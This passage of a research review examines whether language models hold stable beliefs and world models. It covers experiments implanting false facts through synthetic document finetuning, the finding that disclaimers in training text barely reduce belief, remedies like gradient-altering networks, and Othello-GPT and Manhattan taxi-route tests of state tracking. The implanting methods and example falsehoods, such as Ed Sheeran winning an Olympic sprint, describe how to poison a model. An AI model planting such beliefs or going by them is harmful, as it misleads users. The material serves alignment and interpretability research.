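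Facts given to the model by prompting mostly passed the ordinary classifier test, even though the model dropped them under pressure. A researcher who relied on that test would have credited the model with beliefs it did not keep. For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained classifiers to separate true from false, testing each classifier on a fact left out of its training. The classifiers wrongly labeled as true every false event dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated before it. They identified most of the other false facts, but they may have been responding to the unusually large number of words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents rather than to disbelief in the model.

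Longer reasoning did not weaken the beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

### Answers that do not reach decisions

The variety of the training documents affects how much a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks more than it affects the model's direct answers. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model still gave the false answer when asked directly, but used the false claim much less in related tasks. Practitioners at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that their models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but ignored it while working on a task.

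*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measured the gap with a guessing game. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and trained matching copies on the true capitals. In the game, a model answers seven questions about whether a country's capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then uses the answers to pick one of eight cities.

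| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly | Game picked it, true training | Game picked it, false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The game exaggerates the gap somewhat, because its rule corrects any single wrong answer, but the gap also appeared in single questions. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true statements. The false training also lowered Gemma 2's overall accuracy in the game from 88.1% to 61.7%. That drop is much larger than the rise in false capitals can explain, because a mix of answers, some fitting the true capital and some the false one, can lead the rule to a third city.

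These results are consistent with those of Slocum and colleagues. Tian and Rizoiu used repetitive statements and claims about as implausible as the inverse cube law, both of which tend to produce shallow beliefs. But their experiment shows that training can produce a nearly perfect score on direct questions while changing very little else.

### Negation Neglect

Slocum and colleagues also began every document with a disclaimer that it was meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts. Both versions reduced belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether it could trust the documents, it easily found the disclaimer and identified the documents as false.

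In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) named this effect and studied it in detail. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and produced about 10,000 documents for each. Some were Reddit threads debating whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Warnings before and after each document stated that the story was false. One warning, which Penman (2026) reproduces in *Epistemic Goggles*, calls the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end".

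Mayne and colleagues then asked 50 questions about each claim. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The documents with warnings in context, no training | 15.3% |
| Training on documents that also stated the true version | 39.9% |
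| Training on documents with the denial inside the sentence | 0% and 7%, in two tests |

Training without warnings raised belief by 89.9 percentage points, and training with them raised it by 86.1, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

The model mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings. A model can therefore understand a denial while reading it, yet learn only the claim when trained on the same text. This matters for whether models have a connected body of beliefs, because a person who learns a story from a text that repeatedly calls it false will normally remember both the story and the warning, or neither.

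Stating the true version helped much more than warning that the story was false, perhaps because it gave the model something to store in place of the claim. Denials worked best when they were part of the claim's own sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres". This is surprising because models often mishandle "not" when they answer questions. Here, they retained the "not" attached to the claim after training, while the surrounding sentences had little effect.

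Mayne and colleagues also found this failure with documents that labelled the claim "fictional" or "improbable". A model should reject a fictional claim but give an improbable one low confidence, since it could still be true. Neither label had much effect on the model. Penman reports that the group also found that a model trained on examples of misconduct marked as forbidden adopted the misconduct nearly as often as one trained on unmarked examples.

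A case study by Tian and Rizoiu supports the advice to correct the sentence itself. They used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. A Qwen3.5 model trained on the posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the same posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Models still asserted the arrests when the researchers changed the count to 24 but kept the misleading wording. The samples are small, and the results ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across three training runs.

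### Why training loses the warning

Mayne and colleagues attribute the effect to an inductive bias, meaning that training tends to settle on one kind of solution when several would fit the data. A model could learn the documents by storing the claim as true or as a claim that appears in false stories, and they argue that training favours the first. According to Penman, the model can also reach the second solution, but that solution is unstable and further training moves the model away from it.

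The training objective helps explain why the warnings have so little influence. As in pretraining, the model learns only to predict each token from those before it, and every token counts equally. The best prediction after "Sheeran crossed the line" is the same whether the story is true or invented, so training rewards the model for linking Sheeran with the gold medal either way. No token in the document requires the model to answer a later question about whether he won. Penman suggests that the warnings may also have little influence because they contain far fewer tokens than the story. By contrast, when the text reads "Sheeran did not win", the model must predict "not" as part of the claim. This reasoning fits the results, but it does not explain why the model later treats the stored link as a fact.

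An experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that the role a model plays during training affects whether it comes to believe false facts. They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt described some false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the system prompt, the trained model did not believe them. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt already contained the facts, so the model had little need to store them. However, the longer disclaimer also summarised the false facts, and models trained with it still believed the plausible ones. An instruction to pretend was also less effective in documents than in conversations.

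Another experiment shows that a model can learn that a claim is false and still assert it in some settings. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* trained that model on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though it is false, such as that lipoic acid is not a cofactor for a particular enzyme. The trained model correctly reported that Qwen3 believes the claim, whatever the system prompt. It also tended to assert the claim itself, but more often when the system prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude or gave no name. If the model had failed to learn that the claim was false, the name should have made no difference.

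The effect was moderate, and much weaker for false beliefs that could harm a user, such as the idea that a toxic compound forms only at high temperatures. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead, the model reported Qwen3's supposed belief but did not adopt it. The two conditions also differed in quantity, because the prompt could fit at most 30,000 tokens of documents, while training used roughly 20 million.

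### Would ordinary pretraining do the same?

One objection is that these documents are unlike anything in normal training, which rarely includes 10,000 texts that describe an event in detail while denying that it happened. Synthetic documents are also repetitive, and the Apollo team once found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in theirs. Training a finished chat model on such text can damage it in other ways. Up to 10% of the answers from one of the team's models ended in gibberish.

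Slocum and colleagues found that the realism of training documents made little difference to whether a model adopted the false claims in them. Llama 3.3 rated most of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet still came to believe them. Replacing invented experts and institutions with well-known ones, or removing them, did not change belief much. But these tests do not measure the effect of concentrating the false material in training. In ordinary training, a model would see a false story a few times among billions of other texts, many of which might contradict it.

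The training method raises a different doubt. Slocum and colleagues, Penman and the Apollo team all used adapters, which leave the original weights W₀ unchanged and add a small trainable correction to them:

output = W₀x + BAx

B and A are narrow matrices, and their shorter dimension is called the rank. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. An adapter this small might be able to store a claim but not the information that the claim is fictional.

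Limited adapter capacity is probably not the reason. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts even with a rank-1 adapter, although it took ten passes through the documents. More importantly, Penman's remedy stores both the claim and its fictional status in a rank-16 adapter. Training an adapter may still make the wrong solution easier to reach than full training would, and only comparing the two could rule that out.

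The most serious objection is that models do learn from pretraining that Harry Potter is fiction, even though the stories themselves contain no disclaimers. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether various things were real or fictional and recorded the probability it gave to "real". The right-hand column shows the average across 25 copies of the model, each trained on synthetic documents about one false fact.

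| Things asked about | Original model | After training on one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Known fiction, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| Newly invented names, such as the "Ondari River" | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Real counterparts of the invented names | 0.946 | 0.963 |

The original model separated fiction from reality almost perfectly, so pretraining can teach a model what is fictional. The model probably learns this from texts other than the novels, such as encyclopedias, reviews and interviews, which say that Hogwarts is a fictional school and name its inventor and the actors in the films. These texts resemble the two kinds of document that reduced belief in the Sheeran experiment, because they put the correction in the same sentence as the claim or supply the true account. A model's knowledge that Harry Potter is fiction is therefore compatible with Negation Neglect. It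 is good evidence that a normal mixture of texts can prevent the error, but not that a model would learn from a warning on a book's first page.

The table also shows that after training on a single false fact, the model accepted unrelated invented names as real much more often. Its knowledge of famous fiction barely changed, so the damage was mostly to how it handled unfamiliar names.

### Changing the update instead of the text

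If warnings in the text have little effect, researchers could try to change what the model learns from the text. Penman's method, Goggles, uses a set of small networks to alter the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. Each network adds a correction to the gradients for one part of the adapter. The documents contain no warning, and the finished model runs without the extra networks.

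Penman trained Goggles on about 40,000 documents covering 4,000 invented subjects, along with documents for four of the six claims from *Negation Neglect*. For each subject, a copy of the model wrote target answers using a prompt that identified the subject as fictional. One such answer might describe an invented polymer and make clear that it does not exist. Penman then adjusted Goggles until a model that had learned the documents through it gave similar answers without the prompt. Unrelated questions helped keep the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

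The table shows how often a trained Qwen3-8B gave a coherent answer that treated the content as false. Goggles was not trained on any of the test subjects. "Dentist" refers to an invented dentist in Portland, and the last column covers 50 invented things from 50 fields.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 novelists | 50 mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
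| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "planted for a safety test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first two rows reproduce Negation Neglect in a much smaller model. The last row shows in-context distillation, an older kind of remedy that trains a model on the documents and, at the same time, on answers from a copy whose prompt explains that the documents are fiction. It matched or beat Goggles in the two cases Penman tried, but it requires new questions and answers for every subject. Goggles works on new documents after a single training run, which takes about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

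Both remedies show that a model can store a story together with its fictional status, though ordinary training on the documents does not produce this result. Both depend on answers that already treat the story as fiction, which supply the link between claim and status that the model did not learn from the documents. Someone must also know in advance which documents are false, because Penman applied Goggles only to those. The experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, and the effect disappeared when the learning rate was lower than the one used to train Goggles. Penman tested the results with a few questions about each claim and did not use the harder tests of depth, so it is unclear whether the model would keep calling the story fictional under pressure.

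### False facts placed in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger wanted the opposite, a model that would treat any false fact in its prompt as something it already knew. Such a model would help researchers test how models behave in situations that are hard to stage. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a marked statement of the relevant fact before each document. They then put new facts in the same position and counted how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

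On simple questions, this rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model's answers also sometimes treated a false fact as true, but they almost always stated where the fact had come from. The training therefore removed the model's earlier distinction between information in its prompt and its existing knowledge.

The change also appeared in the model's activations. Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from the middle layers into the words they would promote, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. In the original model, the count averaged 0.534 just after a false fact and 0.007 just after a true one. After training, the average for false facts was 0.013. The result held when they refitted the translation method to the trained model, so training had not simply made the activations harder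 to translate.

The trained model stuck to a false fact through two rounds of objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The count did not predict which facts the trained model would defend, so a low count did not guarantee a firm belief. Models trained on documents about one particular fact defended it more reliably.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the share of facts it defended to 55%, but they warn that the model may have learned only to hide its source. The main result was weaker in a larger model. After training on 1,000 or more false facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of them, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

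## Board games and street maps: tests of whether a model tracks a world

Researchers can use board games and street maps to test for a world model in the state-tracking sense, because the correct answers are fully known. The moves so far determine the position exactly, and the rules determine which moves are allowed next. Experiments on belief have no complete answer key, because nobody can list everything a model should say if it believed a given fact.

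### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the other four are full from the start). They gave the network no rules or picture of the board and trained it only to predict the next move. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

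The first version's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain the first version's low error rate. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on games with that opening was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes on the model's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to a network with random weights.

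The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2025) writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this did not impress her at first. Such a flexible probe might itself compute the board from activations that contained only a compressed copy of the moves. A random network also preserves some information about the moves, so the comparison with random weights weakens this objection, but it doesn't rule it out.

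Mitchell changed her mind after *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported a linear representation of the board. A linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly when they were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, compared with 75% for a linear probe trained on colours. The colour probe did worse because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed direction for "black" could work on both. Truth probes trained only on affirmative sentences failed for a similar reason, since part of the signal they used reversed when the sentence contained "not".

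### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. By this count, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

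The edit also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, where it reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned from its training games what follows such positions. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

Few experiments on truth directions have produced evidence as strong as the Othello experiments. Intervening on a truth direction can show that a model becomes more likely to say "correct", but the rules of Othello determine which of 60 possible moves should become legal or illegal after each edit.

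The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and conclude that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### One board or many local rules?

In 2024, student researchers on a project connected with Nanda studied how Othello-GPT computes which player holds each square. As Mitchell describes their findings, the network seems to combine many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just played A4. These rules are sometimes wrong and can contradict one another, but together they almost always give the right board.

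Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. She doubts that such a collection counts as an abstract model, because it would be hard to adapt to, say, a ten-by-ten board.

The students' finding is about how the network computes the board, and it is compatible with the evidence that the network represents one. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take about one layer per move, or up to 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. It therefore has to work out many squares in parallel, and a large set of local rules is a natural way to do that. But the finding does make it less likely that the network could work on a changed game.

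The network also doesn't always need its full internal board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computes them in an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares become readable. This happens more often as the board fills up, perhaps because a simple check is enough when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed late-game predictions as intended, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network appears to use both the board and some shortcuts.

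### Two routes to the same place

A probe can find a state only if researchers guess how the network encodes it, as the failed search for black and white discs shows. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, avoid this problem by testing only what a model predicts. They rely on two facts about any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after one sequence but not after the other. (This holds as long as the description contains no duplicate states.)

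One example is a straight two-way street with four junctions, labelled A, B, C and D from west to east. A driver can move one junction east or west at a time but cannot leave the street.

| Junction | Legal next moves | Is "east, east" legal? | Is "west, west" legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | East | Yes | No |
| B | East or west | Yes | No |
| C | East or west | No | Yes |
| D | West | No | Yes |

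The routes "east" and "east, east, west" from A both end at B. A model that tracks the driver's position should allow the same continuations after both routes. If it allows "east, east" after the first route but not after the second, it has treated B as two different junctions.

The route "east" ends at B, and "east, east" ends at C. A driver can go either way from both junctions, so a model that looks only one move ahead will treat them alike. Two more moves east distinguish the junctions, because they lead from B to D but run off the end of the street from C. A model that allows those two moves from both junctions is treating B and C as the same place.

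Checking only the next move can miss such errors. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A model could predict legal moves nearly as well and still be almost unable to tell positions apart.

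### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions. They trained three networks on routes written as a start, a destination and a sequence of compass directions. The first learned from shortest routes, the second from routes that were shortest under varying simulated traffic, and the third from random walks through the streets.

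All three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. For new pairs of start and end points, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

The table shows how the networks did on the stricter tests. "Same state" is the share of cases in which a network allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same junction with the same destination. "Different states" is the share of continuations legal from one state but not another that the network also allowed only from the first. For the last two columns, the researchers forced the network to take a random legal turn at 1% or 50% of its steps.

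| Training routes | Next turn legal | Junction read by probe | Same state | Different states | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest in traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The first two columns suggest that all three networks learned the city's map well (the 100% figures are rounded, and every network made some errors). But after a few forced turns, the networks trained on efficient routes produced routes along streets that don't exist. The network trained on random walks did much better, with 74% of its routes valid even when detours replaced 75% of its turns.

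Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route would otherwise be impossible. The map from the random-walk network contained streets that leave a junction in one direction but lead in another, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes to give them the same share of mistakes as the network's routes. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's, so the network's errors were not just random.

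The drawing is less direct evidence than it looks, because the program draws every wrong turn as a street. A driver with a perfect map who had lost track of their position would also make systematic wrong turns, and the program would draw those as impossible streets too. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation, tracing much of a taxi model's trouble to losing track of its location in situations unlike its training data. Across rides of increasing distance, the same-state score fell as the rate of illegal moves rose, with a correlation of −0.957.

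The same-state test is also very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the network failed if any turn in any of them had a probability below 1% after the other route. If the continuations contained 1,500 turns in total and the network wrongly gave one turn in 2,000 a probability below 1%, it would pass only about 47% of the time. The random-walk network actually scored 50%, and it scored 100% when the researchers looked at continuations of only one turn.

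The other two networks scored low partly because their training data contained only efficient routes, so they learned to give legal but roundabout turns a low probability. The tests count this as an error. The imaginary streets that appeared after detours are still mistakes, even allowing for the training data.

A different training objective can reduce these problems. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a network also trained to predict its own next internal state produced a map closer to the real one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports higher same-state scores for networks trained to predict several turns at once.

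### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original versions of Othello-GPT, with sharply different results.

| Training games | Same state | Different states | Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | Legal games, 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Championship play | 0% | 27% | 66% | 5% |

They conclude that models trained on random or synthetic data recover more of the underlying structure than models trained on real-world data. Random play should help because it visits many positions that experts avoid. But the model trained on random games also had almost 180 times as many training games, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The taxi models provide some evidence that variety matters. The one trained on routes in traffic had about ten times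 as many examples as the one trained on shortest routes, but did no better overall.

The championship version's collapse is also less dramatic than it seems. Li and colleagues had already found that 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. If those errors were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of them. When nobody replaced the network's moves, every game it produced was legal, but if it always played its top prediction from the same opening position, it would have produced the same game each time.

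A network might also score zero on the same-state test even if it tracks the board. Two orders of play can reach the same board but suggest players with different habits, so a network trained to predict what experts do, rather than what the rules allow, might reasonably predict different moves. But this doesn't explain the illegal moves, and the probes also recovered the board less accurately from this version, with 9.4% of squares wrong at the best layer.

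### Planets without Newton

A network that tracks a state should find it easier to learn new tasks that depend on that state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this on planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on 10 million sequences of planets' positions in simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits.

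They then finetuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows Newton's law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

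Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to how the network received positions. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins started out no more related than any other two, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together, so it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

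Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the networks robust to small errors. A network that received the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the orbit almost perfectly, but encoded the force less accurately. It seemed to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done before Newton. A network limited to the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly and the shape of the orbit less well.

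The ellipse network made better long-range predictions without learning forces, so a network can fail a test for Newton's law and still have a compact model of the orbits. However, Liu and colleagues simplified the task by using the same gravitational strength in every system, and they relied on linear probes. They also did not show that their networks could use what they had learned about forces on new tasks.

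Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. When they finetuned networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. They suggest that the networks recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. Their results on other tasks are more favourable. After finetuning, a network that had already learned to predict Othello moves could tell which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that had not. The first network must therefore have retained a good deal about the board beyond which moves are legal.

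### Language models as simulators

The networks in these experiments learned one domain from scratch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether general language models could simulate an entire text environment. An agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the model must produce the response the real program would give. The table shows how often the model's response exactly matched the program's in four environments. The first two models had three examples in the prompt, and the third was trained on tens of thousands of recorded sessions.

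| Model | Household tasks | School science | Text adventure | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, finetuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

Finetuning gave a small model a very large advantage, but part of it probably came from learning the programs' exact phrasing. A prompted model could fail just because it described the right state in different words.

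Li and colleagues then tested whether small mistakes accumulate. Agents completed tasks inside the simulation, and the researchers replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the agents' success rate in these replays by their success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. For the finetuned Qwen model, this ratio averaged 0.96 on household tasks, 0.91 in science and 0.92 in the text adventure, but only 0.67 in the shop. The shop ratio was low mostly because the model had to invent search results. When the researchers supplied real results at the start, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A model can't track products it has no information about, so this failure is little evidence about coherence.

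The researchers conclude that trained models "maintain coherent latent state". Their experiments measured text and task success, not activations, so the results show that output stays coherent over long sessions but not how the model produces it. The ratio also doesn't capture every error, since an agent can succeed in the real environment even if the simulation got some details wrong. The models did handle new room layouts and room types in the household tasks, so they had learned more than a fixed set of rooms.

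### From small networks to general language models

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict the next token can develop an internal representation of a state it never sees directly and use it to make predictions. The training objective alone therefore doesn't rule out a language model having a world model.

The Othello-GPT results don't show that a chatbot tracks the events in a story the same way. Othello-GPT learned from millions of games about one small world, where every token changes the state of the board and that state alone determines which moves are legal. Ordinary text describes countless situations, leaves most of each one unstated and often continues in ways that have little to do with the facts. But chatbots also have advantages over Othello-GPT, since they are much larger and can write down intermediate states as they reason.

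*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave models descriptions of objects moving between boxes, then asked what one box contained. A probe at the end of the prompt could not recover the contents of all the boxes, whereas a probe of Othello-GPT can read the whole board after each move. The models appeared to gather the relevant information only once the question identified the box. A model can therefore answer questions about a situation correctly without keeping a running record of all of it.

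Earlier work found that text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed a tracking test with boxes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used more natural stories and found the ability in models with fewer than one billion parameters.

The same-state test has also exposed inconsistencies in general language models. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave the models two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether a further statement was consistent with each set. GPT-4's answers matched on every statement tested in only 21% of cases. The best model, a version of Qwen 1.5, did so in 53%.

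Again, a model can score low without being very confused. The researchers tried five statements per case and counted any mismatch as a failure. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 21%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

The 2025 study of orbits included a small test of three stronger models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and 10 values of the force on it, and had to fill in the other 440. Most predictions were poor, and none of the models' answers fitted Newton's law. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise this from a few examples. The test therefore measures whether models apply a law unprompted, and a model that knows the law could still fail.

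Models can also write a world model as an explicit program. But in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), only 28 of 134 working programs for games exactly matched the reference structure, partly because there are often several reasonable ways to describe a game.

In February 2025, Mitchell concluded that claims of abstract world models in language models lacked strong evidence. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she uses computer scientist Jacob Andreas's scale, which runs from a table of stored answers, through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets), to a full simulator. A model that tracks who is doing what in a story is like an orrery because it follows changes but can't answer questions about what would happen if the underlying causes were different.

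Mitchell's verdict still seems right for abstract, causal models of the wider world. Having such a model is a stricter requirement than tracking a state, and she accepts that Othello-GPT's internal board affects its moves. The later work on text environments strengthens the case that language models can follow a changing situation, but it doesn't show that they use an abstract model instead of many local rules. Mitchell suspects that people use both.

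### State tests and negation tests

The same-state test resembles the paraphrase check. Two routes to the same junction are like two wordings of the same fact, and a coherent model should treat what comes after either one in the same way. The different-state test resembles the negation check, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" describe different situations and should lead to different conclusions.

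The negation tests are harder to interpret because some blanks have many right answers and some questions read as if the "not" were a mistake. State tests avoid both problems.

The prompt in a state test contains everything needed to work out the answer, whereas most of the negation tests depend on facts stored in the model's weights, which are harder to retrieve reliably.

Othello contains something like negation, because trapping a disc turns "yours" into "mine". The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games handles long chains of these reversals almost perfectly, so language models' trouble with "not" is unlikely to mean that such networks can't represent a reversal. Training is a more likely cause, because a language model that gives too little weight to a "not" can still predict most of the following words correctly, whereas a network that misses a flipped disc will soon predict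 illegal moves.

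## What would count as evidence of a stable internal model

Negation tests, truth probes and street-map tests measure different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers need a standard for deciding whether the results show that a model has beliefs or a world model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes one for beliefs. Li and colleagues, whose robot vacuum cleaner example illustrated the state-tracking sense of "world model", propose one for internal representations of a system's state.

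### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside a language model because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs don't work on it. An economist can pay people according to how accurate their forecasts are, which gives them a reason to state their real confidence. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

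They set four criteria, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The right-hand column of the table gives hypothetical representations that would each fail one criterion but do well on the others.

| Criterion | Requirement | A representation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right about subjects the model should know | Marks what is true in one fantasy novel, and applies this to the real world |
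| Coherence | Verdicts fit together across negation, rewording and combination | Right about every affirmative test sentence, but ignores "not" |
| Uniformity | One method of reading it works for all subjects | Lies along one direction for cities and an unrelated one for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Readable by a probe, but later layers ignore it |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs would help explain why a model succeeds at its tasks. They compare the researcher to someone interpreting an unknown language, who starts by assuming that speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room, rather than about harder subjects such as monetary policy. A model can meet the criterion and still hold some false beliefs, such as one learned from invented documents that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint, if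 it is right about most ordinary facts. But accuracy alone can't show whether a model represents what is true or what is widely accepted, as the debate over truth probes showed.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model should give the two possibilities probabilities that add up to 1. The criterion also covers compound sentences, so a method that reads a model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and".

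Uniformity differs from the other requirements because it exists for the benefit of researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth in a separate way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. But researchers could not read its beliefs about a new subject, which is what they most want to do. Better methods could also change whether the same model counts as uniform. If the truth of "A and B" always became readable a few layers after the truth of A and of B, a rule for finding the right layer would restore uniformity.

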